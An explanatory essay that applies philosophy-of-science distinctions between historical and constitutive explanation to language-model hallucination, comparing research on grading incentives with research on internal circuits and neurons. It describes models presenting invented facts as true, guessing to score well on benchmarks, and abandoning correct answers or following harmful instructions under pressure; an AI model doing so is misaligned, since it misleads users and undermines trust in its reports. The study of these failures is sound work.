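# Explaining neural network failures by training history and by internal mechanism

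## What it means to explain a failure by its history or by its make-up

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts on examples before anyone puts the program to use. Because no engineer writes the rules it works by, there is usually no faulty line of code to point to when it fails, as when a language model (a network that produces text) gives a false answer in a confident tone. Some people look for the reason in the model's history, meaning the examples its developers trained it on and the results that the training rewarded. Others look at its make-up, meaning the parts of the finished network and how they work together when it processes a question. Philosophers of science call an explanation etiological if it cites the earlier events that brought something about, and constitutive if it cites the parts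 of a system, and their organization, that give it a capacity.

The philosopher Petri Ylikoski, in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, illustrates the difference with three questions about a glass: how it became fragile, what makes it fragile, and why it broke. Explaining how it became fragile means describing the process that produced it and what in that process left it fragile rather than robust. Explaining what makes it fragile means describing its molecules and the bonds between them, without mentioning earlier events. Explaining why it broke means identifying the trigger, such as a hammer blow or a high note. Ylikoski counts the questions about becoming fragile and breaking as causal, and the question about what makes the glass fragile as constitutive. In ordinary language, "Why is the glass fragile?" can be a request for either the glass's history or its molecular structure.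 An answer that is correct on one reading gives the wrong kind of information on the other, which Ylikoski calls a category mistake.

Suppose a user asks a language model what year a minor railway bridge opened, and the model gives the wrong year. Someone who asks "Why did the model make that up?" may want to know how training produced a tendency to name a year when the model has no reliable record of one, what that tendency consists of inside the model, or what triggered it this time, such as the wording of the question or something earlier in the conversation. They may not have decided which of these they mean.

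The tendency is a disposition, meaning what the model would do in specified circumstances, whether or not they ever occur. People rarely state those circumstances. Ylikoski observes that glass is fragile and iron is not, but only at ordinary temperatures; an iron bar that is cold enough will probably break too. Similarly, a model that invents dates does so under conditions that speakers take for granted, and it might hardly ever do so if it had a search engine. Sometimes the surroundings matter more than anything inside. Ylikoski's example is an electric drill forgotten inside a nuclear reactor. The drill can cause a disaster, but it would be foolish to take it apart to find out why. Much the same is true of a mildly unreliable model whose answers a hospital copies straight into prescriptions.

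### Salmon's distinction and what Craver made of it

The terms go back to the American philosopher Wesley Salmon, who held that to explain something is to show the causal mechanisms responsible for it. In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), he distinguished two aspects of explanation. The etiological aspect traces an event's causal history. The constitutive aspect concerns "the internal causal mechanisms that account for E's nature", where E is the event (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*).

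Salmon drew his examples almost entirely from physics. Carl Craver, a philosopher who works mainly on neuroscience, applied the distinction to the life sciences, where it is more useful. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, by Siegel and Craver, gives the example of human kidneys, which keep the concentration of the blood plasma steady. One can explain this by describing how kidneys develop in the embryo or how natural selection shaped them, or by describing how the parts of a kidney work together. Siegel and Craver call these explanations "from before and from within". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has an example closer to a trained network, because it concerns something learned. How children develop the ability to recall episodes from their lives is a question about causal history, while how human beings encode such episodes is a question about working parts.

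A constitutive explanation must describe how a system's parts are organized as well as what they are. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, builds on an earlier analysis by the philosopher Robert Cummins, who held that one explains a system's capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of its components. The circulatory system can deliver oxygen to the tissues because the heart can pump, the arteries can convey and the valves can direct the flow. Craver adds that the components must be in the right places and act in the right order and at the right rate. He contrasts the circulatory system with a glass of gin, whose volume is just the sum of the volumes in it, however one stirs. Hearts and kidneys can't be rearranged so freely. In a neural network, too, the same components connected differently would do something else.

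Restating a capacity in other words is also not enough to explain it. The standard example is a sleeping pill that works because of its "dormitive virtue", which Siegel and Craver use to illustrate descriptions that reveal nothing about a mechanism. "The model made up the year because it hallucinates" is the same kind of explanation, at least if the question is what the tendency to hallucinate consists in. But a generalization that fails to explain a tendency can still help explain one instance of it. Siegel and Craver imagine a balloon that pops while being heated with a hair dryer. The gas law helps explain why it popped, because it relates the gas's volume to its temperature and pressure. The law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, since that is the regularity it describes. Similarly, "this model guesses when it has no record of a fact" may, together with the user's question,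 help explain one wrong year, but it does not explain why the model guesses.

Ylikoski gives each kind of explanation a standard form. In the etiological form, an event happened in certain circumstances because of earlier events and their organization in space and time. In the constitutive form, a system has a certain capacity in certain circumstances because of its components and their organization. The two forms are built alike, but the first explains an event, which can include coming to have a property, while the second explains a capacity. Ylikoski faults Craver and others for saying that mechanisms explain a system's "behaviour", because the word covers both what a system did and what it is able to do. Writing about AI has the same weakness, since "Why does the model behave like this?" could be about a particular incident or about the model in general.

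### What training does to a network

A language model splits text into short pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers and ends with a probability for every piece that could come next. The surrounding program picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and starts again. This randomness matters for triggers because the same question may get a right answer on one occasion and a wrong one on the next. Each layer's calculations depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of them. The numbers that pass through the layers as the model processes a particular text are its activations. These differ with every question, while the weights stay as training left them unless someone trains or edits the model further.

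Training normally starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. After many such steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. In reward-based training, which comes later, the model produces whole answers, and human raters, a second model or an automatic check score each one. The procedure then shifts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An incentive-level account explains a model's behaviour by these data, objectives and rewards, and it is the form that etiological explanation takes for neural networks. The reward is a number used to adjust the weights, and the term "incentive" implies nothing about what the model wants.

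Training affects a model's later answers only through the weights, so in principle one could explain an answer from the weights alone, without the training history. In practice, a person learns almost nothing by looking at billions of weights. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that represent something, such as "this name is familiar". A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they strengthen or weaken each other. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers use an intervention, a deliberate change to one factor made to see what else changes. They run the model on a question and switch the feature off, turn it up, or replace its value with the value from a run on another question, then see whether the answer changes. A circuit-level account explains behaviour by the features and connections identified this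 way.

A circuit-level account can be causal or constitutive, depending on what it describes. If it traces how a question activated certain features, which suppressed others and led the model to output a year, it is a detailed causal account of how the trigger produced a single answer. A constitutive account explains a disposition by describing how the model is set up to treat questions of a certain kind. Researchers often mean both at once, which is fine as long as they know which claim their evidence supports. An intervention on one question is evidence about that question, and researchers need to test many more to establish how the model is disposed to answer in general.

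### Why constitution takes no time

Causes need time to produce their effects, and pretraining a large model can take months. Constitution, on Ylikoski's account, is synchronous. A glass is fragile as soon as it has the relevant molecular structure, and if that structure changes, its fragility changes at the same instant. Suppose an engineer overwrites some of a model's weights in March, and nobody asks a question that reveals the difference until April. The edit and the revealing answer are separate events a month apart, but the model has its new disposition as soon as it has the new weights.

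Ylikoski traces this to the fact that a capacity and its basis do not exist independently. A cause and its effect are distinct, so the effect can outlast the cause. A glass can outlast the furnace that made it, and a model still tends to guess after the data that instilled the tendency is deleted. But a glass stays fragile only while it has a structure that makes it fragile. This does not make the capacity identical to the structure, since different structures can make objects fragile, and a single object can stay fragile while its structure changes. Philosophers call this multiple realization. Two language models may guess equally often because of different circuits, so an explanation that is right about one may not be right about the other, however similar their answers look.

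Constitution is also asymmetric. The parts and their organization give the system its capacities, but the capacities do not make up the parts. Ylikoski bases this asymmetry on existence, since parts can exist without the system but the system cannot exist without any parts. Explanation therefore runs from the parts to the capacity.

Philosophers disagree about how a phenomenon depends on its components. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, read Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) as making the dependence mutual. In 2021 Craver and colleagues revised the theory to define components as whatever lies causally between a phenomenon's input and its output. Baumgartner and Casini object that this makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation, so it loses what was distinctive about it. They also dispute the experimental tests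 for telling components from non-components. Their objection has some force for neural networks, because activations do lie causally between question and answer, and switching a feature off is a causal manipulation. But Ylikoski's distinction seems to survive it. He grants that scientists use causal manipulation to discover what constitutes a capacity, but denies that this makes constitution causal, since nobody can intervene on a capacity's basis without intervening on the system that has the capacity. In a neural network, the activations on a given occasion cause the answer, while the disposition to give such answers consists in the weights and their arrangement.

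### Contrasts and differences

Etiological and constitutive explanations both have to pick out what is relevant, because most of what happened during a model's training has nothing to do with its answer about the bridge, and neither does most of what is inside the model. Being part of the causal story is not enough to make something relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* recounts a billiard-ball example that the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock used to make this point against Salmon. A player chalks a cue and strikes the ball, which rolls away with a blue spot on it. The ball carries the spot along just as it carries its momentum, and Salmon's theory gave no reason why the momentum should help explain the ball's movement and the spot should not. Hitchcock wanted explanations to identify what the outcome depends on, which rules out the chalk mark because the ball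 would have rolled the same way without it.

Ylikoski applies the idea of difference-making to both kinds of explanation. One thing explains another if the second would have been different without the first. The imagined change is to earlier events in an etiological explanation, and to the system's parts or their organization in a constitutive one. Absences can make a difference in both kinds. A model may guess because its training included hardly any examples of declining to answer, or because one component suppresses another that would otherwise have stopped the guess.

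What counts as different depends on the comparison, which Ylikoski illustrates with two laptops. You and a friend own the same model, but yours is slow on heavy computations. The keyboards and hard drives are alike, so they are part of the background. Only one laptop has a sticker, but a sticker doesn't affect speed. Your friend's laptop also has twice as much working memory, which explains why yours is slow *rather than* fast like your friend's. The alternative in a why-question, here being fast, is called the contrast, and it determines which differences are relevant. Ylikoski writes the full form of an explanation, with a contrast at each end, as *a* rather than *a\** explains *b* rather than *b\**, against a background *U*. In this example, having half the memory rather than the full amount explains why your laptop is slow rather than fast, all else about the two machines being equal.

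We can ask several such questions about the model's wrong year for the bridge. To explain why it guessed rather than declined, we look at how training scored wrong answers against admissions of ignorance, or at whatever inside the model favours answering over declining. The reason it said 1911 rather than 1908 may be quite different, for example that 1911 appears more often in the training text near the names of similar bridges. An entirely correct explanation of the guessing can therefore leave the choice of year unexplained. The explanation also depends on which model we compare this one with. If a second model had the same pretraining but declines where this one guesses, the explanation must lie in something that came after pretraining. If we instead compare it with a model whose pretraining text happened to give the bridge's date, the pretraining does make the difference. People who disagree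 about "the" cause of a failure have sometimes just picked different contrasts, and once they agree on one, the answer is a matter of fact.

Spelling out the contrast also shows whether a question is about history or make-up. The question is constitutive if the alternatives are capacities, such as a tendency to guess rather than a tendency to decline, and etiological if they are events, such as acquiring the tendency in training rather than losing it there. Every cause has earlier causes and most parts have smaller parts, but Ylikoski argues that an explanation of either kind requires only that the facts it cites are true, not that they are explained too. A circuit-level account therefore does not have to explain where the circuit came from, and an incentive-level account does not have to identify which weights the reward changed.

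### Two open questions

The two accounts may be able to conflict even though they explain different things. Ylikoski holds that etiological explanation (by history) and constitutive explanation (by make-up) are distinct but not always separate. He points to developmental explanation, which shows how a system's early capacities turned into its later ones and so mixes history with make-up. A trained network looks like a case for this kind of explanation. Claims about what training is supposed to have instilled and claims about what researchers find inside are about the same weights, so one could conceivably count as evidence against the other. A rival scheme sorts the accounts by the levels of analysis of the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes and why from the algorithm it uses and from the hardware that runs it. Whether incentive-level and circuit-level accounts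 compete, answer different questions or correct each other is therefore still unsettled.

The other, practical question is which explanation a developer owes the readers of an incident report. When a developer publishes one after its system has done harm, users, regulators and the person who received the false answer want to know why it happened. Their question is ambiguous in the way the glass example shows, and a report of a few pages cannot cover all of a model's training and all of its circuitry, so the developer has to choose what to explain.

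## One failure explained both ways: confident false answers

A language model hallucinates when it presents a plausible falsehood as fact. Of all neural network failures, this one probably has the fullest explanations by both training history and internal mechanism. The explanation based on incentives comes mainly from researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the one based on internal circuits comes mainly from researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

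Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They argue that pretraining makes such errors likely and that the way the field grades its models then works against removing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment.

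### Why pretraining produces false answers

Models repeat some of the many falsehoods in their training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that models would still make errors if every training text were true, because producing true statements is harder than telling true statements from false ones, and some statements can't be classified as true or false from the training data.

To make this precise, they take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. They then use the pretrained model as a classifier. It accepts a text as valid if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the classifier's test consists of true texts drawn as in training, and the other half of errors picked at random. Let G be the probability that the model generates an error, and M the share of the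 test that the classifier gets wrong. Then

G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a correction that pretraining tends to make small. Leaving the corrections aside, a model generates errors at least twice as often as it misclassifies texts in the test.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must give that text a probability above 1/|E|. The test contains the text with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to G as to M. The classifier rejects true texts when the model gives each of them very little probability. This can happen with one-off facts, which are individually rare but may together make up much of the training data. A model that matches its training data has to generate improbable texts about as often as they occur there. The true ones among them can account for at most |V|/|E|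 of that probability, and the rest goes to errors. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and an admission of ignorance.

The correction δ is the difference between the share of generated texts that lie above the threshold and the share of training texts that do. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a minimal check on a weather forecaster, whose average forecast should agree with how often it rains. If δ were large, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold together would make the training text more probable, so a training procedure that maximizes this probability should remove most of the difference.

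A model that doesn't match the data can therefore avoid errors. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and declines all others. The bound applies to base models, which have only been pretrained, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, calls inevitability a misconception, because models can abstain when uncertain.

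The minimum error rate depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and colleagues consider questions whose answers follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing one person's doesn't help with another's. For these, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect false answers on at least about 20% of birthdays. Country capitals, by contrast, appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next would be something new. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The full theorem subtracts δ and two terms that shrink as the number of possible wrong answers and the number of training examples grow. With a hundred million examples and 364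 wrong dates per person, those two terms lower the 20% to roughly 18%.

Missing facts do not explain every error. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in multi-letter pieces, which makes counting letters harder, and a sister model that first wrote out the letters got the right answer. Kalai and colleagues class this error as a case of a poor model for the task. In the *Nature* version, they suggest that invented references may also belong in this category. Authors and publishers mention a publication in many places, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet references are a notorious source of hallucinations. A network may store titles less reliably than a database would. This conjecture bears on the best-known example in the circuit-level account, which concerns the title of a paper.

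The mathematics also requires someone to have divided the texts into valid ones and errors. An earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala had no such division. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training documents could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it generates a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The later bound allows any set of errors, which makes it more general, but the theory does not determine what is true.

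### Why the errors survive later training

Kalai and colleagues cite several methods of training after pretraining that reduce hallucinations. They think hallucinations persist largely because of benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing, like a student on an exam where blanks earn nothing. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented details.

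They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that a guess is right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is above t. Take a guess that is 60% likely to be right. Without a penalty it can expect 0.6, against 0 for declining. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the guess can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and declining is better. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.)

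| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

Rewarding admissions of uncertainty, instead of penalizing errors, can create the same incentive. If declining earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, so declining is again the better choice.

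The experiment in the *Nature* version shows how scoring by accuracy alone can discourage a useful fix. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models. They then added a simple check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table gives the results when the models were told nothing about scoring. The shares of wrong and declined answers are derived from the average scores they report, to within a point or two.

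| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, even at a penalty of zero, where the procedure had the model pick the better of its two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

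This is good evidence about what developers have reason to adopt, but weaker evidence about how a model learns to guess, because the experiment changed the instructions and the scoring but not the training. Benchmarks affect a model through its developers, who choose data and methods partly by the scores. Those choices evidently vary. Without any instruction about scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro hardly any, although developers compare their models on much the same benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues warn that they did not set up a controlled comparison between models, but a gap of that size suggests that how much a model guesses depends a good deal on things other than the grading practices common to the whole field.

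### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

The circuit-level account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a second, more readable model that approximates it. This second model replaces the original's neurons with 30 million features, which the researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they trace which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. After fixing the features' labels and groupings, they test the hypothesis by intervening on the same features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

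The first test used an invented sportsman, Michael Batkin. When given an unfinished sentence about the sport he plays, outside a conversation, the model completed it with "pickleball." When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the model responded that it was sorry but could find no record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "basketball."

The refusal came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switch this group on, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly. Michael Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model then answers. On this account, a familiar name normally stops the model from declining.

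The interventions mostly supported this explanation. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned those features down on the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

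Lindsey and colleagues also studied a false answer that the model gives without any tampering. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a co-author of the Anthropic study, it declined. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson, but several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers turned these features down substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. They tentatively suggest that the model recognized Karpathy's name, which suppressed the refusal, although it had no reliable record of what he had written. Once it was going to answer, a famous paper from his field was a reasonable guess.

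The researchers report that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes. The readable model reproduces the original imperfectly, and their diagrams simplify the readable model further. They call their cases existence proofs, meaning that the mechanism operates on these prompts. They suspect, but cannot guarantee, that it operates on others.

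Similar findings for other models make it less likely that the circuit is peculiar to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features that distinguish known from unknown athletes, films and other entities. According to its workshop abstract, they could use these features to make a model decline questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for ones it didn't. They also found that the features disrupt attention, the part of a network that carries information from one word to another, so that facts about an entity do not reach the place where the answer begins. The Anthropic diagrams would not show this disruption, because they hold each prompt's attention patterns fixed.

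A model can recognize a name and still get the facts wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that this small Google model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Interventions on its recognition features still worked in that case. A forum post is weak evidence, but it fits the Karpathy case, in which the relevant features apparently tracked whether the model recognized a person rather than whether it could answer the question about him.

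### Neurons that predict false answers, and when they arise

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity predicts false answers. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without declining. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was producing the answer, and fitted a classifier to predict from these contributions whether the answer was false. The fitting method favours using few neurons, and the resulting classifier uses fewer than one in a thousand, which they call hallucination-associated neurons, or H-Neurons.

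On fresh trivia questions, the H-Neuron classifiers correctly judged 70% to 84% of answers, depending on the model. Classifiers built on the same number of random neurons got 56% to 68% right. The H-Neuron classifiers also mostly did better on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the H-Neuron classifier scored 43% on questions about non-existent things, compared with 51% for the one built on random neurons.

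Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. At higher factors, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading information in the prompt, abandon a right answer when a user disputed it, and carry out harmful instructions, though the trend was uneven in some models. The researchers infer that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy requests even when that means sacrificing truth or safety, and that guessing is one form of it. This broadens what needs to be explained. A circuit that weighs familiar names against a default refusal does not obviously explain why a model gives in to a user who disputes a right answer.

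To find out when H-Neurons arise, Gao and colleagues compared each finished model with its base model. Classifiers fitted to the finished models predicted false answers in the base models better than chance, for all six models and all three question sets. The neurons' weights also changed less than average between the base and finished models. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons emerge in pretraining and that later training largely preserves them. Ferrando and colleagues found that the features they identified in a base model also influence whether the conversational version declines to answer, which suggests that later training put an existing mechanism to a new use.

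This and the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which named a sport for Batkin when it completed text but declined in conversation, suggest that pretraining may produce the means of recognizing a name and later training may connect them to a habit of declining. The evidence comes from comparing finished models. It indicates that the neurons formed before the end of pretraining but does not show what in pretraining produced them. Gao and colleagues blame next-word prediction, which rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true, but they did not train a model with a different objective to see whether the neurons would still appear.

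A later check supports part of their case. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on two small Google models with a stricter way of labelling answers. The neurons again predicted false answers, very well for biomedical questions but only modestly for general questions taken from web searches. Switching them off had small effects, lowering one model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2% and the other's on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. One would hope that disabling the source of false answers would raise accuracy. But the judging rule that Cavus and colleagues describe has the scoring problem raised in the OpenAI papers. It counts an explicit refusal as incorrect, so some of the lost accuracy may come from questions that the models now declined to answer.

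The check also casts doubt on the idea that these particular neurons are where hallucination happens. In one model, the method selected 22 neurons across three sets of questions, and 19 of them were strongly correlated with neurons it had not selected. Refitting the classifier on resampled data gave selections that only partly overlapped. If many neurons carry nearly the same signal, a method designed to select only a few will choose among them more or less arbitrarily. The selected neurons can still be useful for detecting false answers, but that isn't enough to establish the constitutive claim that the tendency to give such answers consists in these neurons and their connections.

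### The two accounts side by side

The questions about papers by Karpathy and Batson show a difference between the two accounts. Under right-or-wrong benchmark grading, a guess beats an admission of ignorance for both authors, so the grading argument cannot explain why the model guessed for one and declined for the other. The circuit-level account can, because one name activated the "known answer" features and the other did not. But a diagram of one model's features does little to explain why language models keep guessing at all when their developers want them to decline, whereas the grading argument gives a reason that could apply across the industry. Lindsey and colleagues also look beyond their diagrams to explain this, and trace hallucination to a pretraining objective that rewards plausible guesses.

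The two accounts also imply different patterns of error. On the singleton argument, false answers should be most frequent for facts that appear rarely in the training data. On the circuit-level account, the familiarity of the name also matters. The model should do worst when the user asks something obscure about a well-known person, and it should mostly refuse questions about people it doesn't know at all. These predictions are compatible, since the singleton bound concerns base models and the circuit belongs to a model with further training. A test would have to vary the frequency of the name and the frequency of the fact separately.

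Neither explanation covers everything that people call hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorts false answers by rewording the question. Some errors persist under every wording tested, while others are corrected under at least one. The sorting depends on which wordings the researchers try, as the paper acknowledges. Still, the argument from missing facts fits the persistent errors much better. If the model answers correctly after a rewording, it had the fact, and the explanation has to identify what in the original wording triggered the error.

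The repairs differ in who can carry them out and how soon they take effect. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer. The organizations that run those benchmarks would have to agree, and the effect on training would show only in later models, though the four models in their experiment already declined more often when the question stated a higher threshold. A circuit-level repair acts on an existing model. A developer could monitor the "known answer" features or the H-Neurons and flag an answer that looks like a guess. Using them to change the model is harder. Gao and colleagues report that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons does not control hallucination well enough, and that a workable method would also have to keep the model useful. The developer would probably have to repeat the work for each model, since different circuits may cause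 another model to decline or guess.

The two explanations differ in scope. The bound applies to pretrained language models of any architecture, and the grading argument applies to anything that takes a right-or-wrong test. Both concern rates and tendencies, so neither implies that a particular model will get a particular question wrong. Researchers found the familiar-name circuit in one model, using a handful of prompts they selected partly because their tools worked on them. *H-Neurons* has an intermediate scope, covering six models and thousands of questions, but its evidence for a correlation is stronger than its evidence for a mechanism. Because Kalai and colleagues did not look inside any model and Lindsey and colleagues did not vary how theirs was trained, connecting the two accounts directly would require training the same base model under two scoring rules and comparing what happens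 to the default refusal.

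## The view that the two accounts answer different questions

Kalai and colleagues attribute confident false answers to pretraining and grading, while Lindsey and colleagues attribute them to familiar names that suppress a default refusal. Both may be right if the first account explains how models came to guess and the second explains what makes a particular model guess. Biologists reached a similar position decades earlier, when they argued about whether an animal's evolution or its physiology was the real cause of its behaviour.

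### Mayr's warbler

In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers and considered all of them legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species has evolved genes that make it migrate in response to certain signals, unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, which stays all year. The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to leave. And a mass of cold air passed over the area on 25 August.

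Mayr called the short days and the cold air proximate causes, because they acted on this individual bird. The lack of winter food and the bird's genetic constitution were ultimate causes, which had shaped the species through thousands of generations of natural selection. He held that a complete understanding requires both, and that many heated arguments about "the cause" of something arose because one side meant a proximate cause and the other an ultimate one.

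Mayr illustrated this with a passage by the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb objected that a tadpole fed on thyroid gland grows legs at any age, even when far too young to live on land. But the feeding experiment shows what makes an individual tadpole grow legs, not why frogs evolved to grow them. In *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues summarize Mayr's position as the view that proximate and ultimate causes address different questions and are not alternatives. They ask whether the division is still useful, since an animal's activities can also affect how its species evolves.

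Mayr's distinction does not exactly match Salmon's. Mayr counts as proximate both the cold air, which is a trigger, and the readiness to migrate, which is a state of the bird. He counts the bird's genetic constitution as ultimate because selection produced it, even though it is part of the bird's present make-up. Training is also an imperfect match for natural selection, because selection changes a species over generations, while training changes a single network, much as learning changes a single animal.

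### Tinbergen's gulls and the behaviour of machines

In 1963, the Dutch biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour: what produces it in the animal, how it helps the animal survive, how it develops during the animal's life, and how it evolved. The question about development covers learning. Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, notes that Tinbergen added this question to three that he credited to the biologist Julian Huxley.

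One of Tinbergen's own examples was the black-headed gull, which removes the empty eggshell from its nest soon after a chick hatches. Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962) investigated both what this habit is for and what triggers it in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L*. Carrion crows and herring gulls found white eggs more easily than eggs of the normal colour, which suggests that the white inside of a broken shell could reveal the brood to predators. Separate tests examined what the gull responds to. According to a teaching page from Reed College (2006), the birds removed shells that were empty or filled with cotton wool or plaster, but not shells that Tinbergen had weighted with lead to match a chick. A gull that started to pick up a weighted shell stopped immediately. Weight apparently keeps the bird from throwing out a chick that is still half inside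 its shell. Neither kind of experiment could have answered the other's question.

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, applied Tinbergen's questions to AI systems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Iyad Rahwan had wondered why only computer scientists were studying the behaviour of algorithms, and he gathered 22 colleagues from fields including robotics, economics, anthropology and evolutionary biology to call for a new science of machine behaviour. *Concept 1*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Rahwan went on to direct a research centre, grants that machines and organisms differ fundamentally but maintains that the questions apply to both. Machines have mechanisms that produce their behaviour, they develop as information from their environment shapes what they do, and their behaviour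 has consequences that make some machines more common than others. The remaining question concerns a machine's evolutionary history, which for software would include what developers carried over from earlier systems.

In this scheme, the familiar-name circuit answers the question about the mechanism of hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining answers the one about its development. Their argument about benchmarks fits better under consequences, because a model that guesses gets higher scores, and developers keep and copy what scores well. Their incentive-level account therefore answers at least two of Tinbergen's questions, and evidence for the part about pretraining does not automatically support the part about benchmarks.

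Tinbergen did not claim that his four questions were cleanly separate. Taborsky quotes him as calling the classification "pragmatic rather than logical", and goes further by calling the separation a logical error. Survival value helps drive evolution, so it can hardly be an alternative to it. Understanding how a behaviour develops also requires considering both what causes it and what it is good for. Taborsky would treat development as a separate dimension, since one can ask about a trait's mechanism and benefits in a young animal as well as in an adult.

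### Dretske's thermostat

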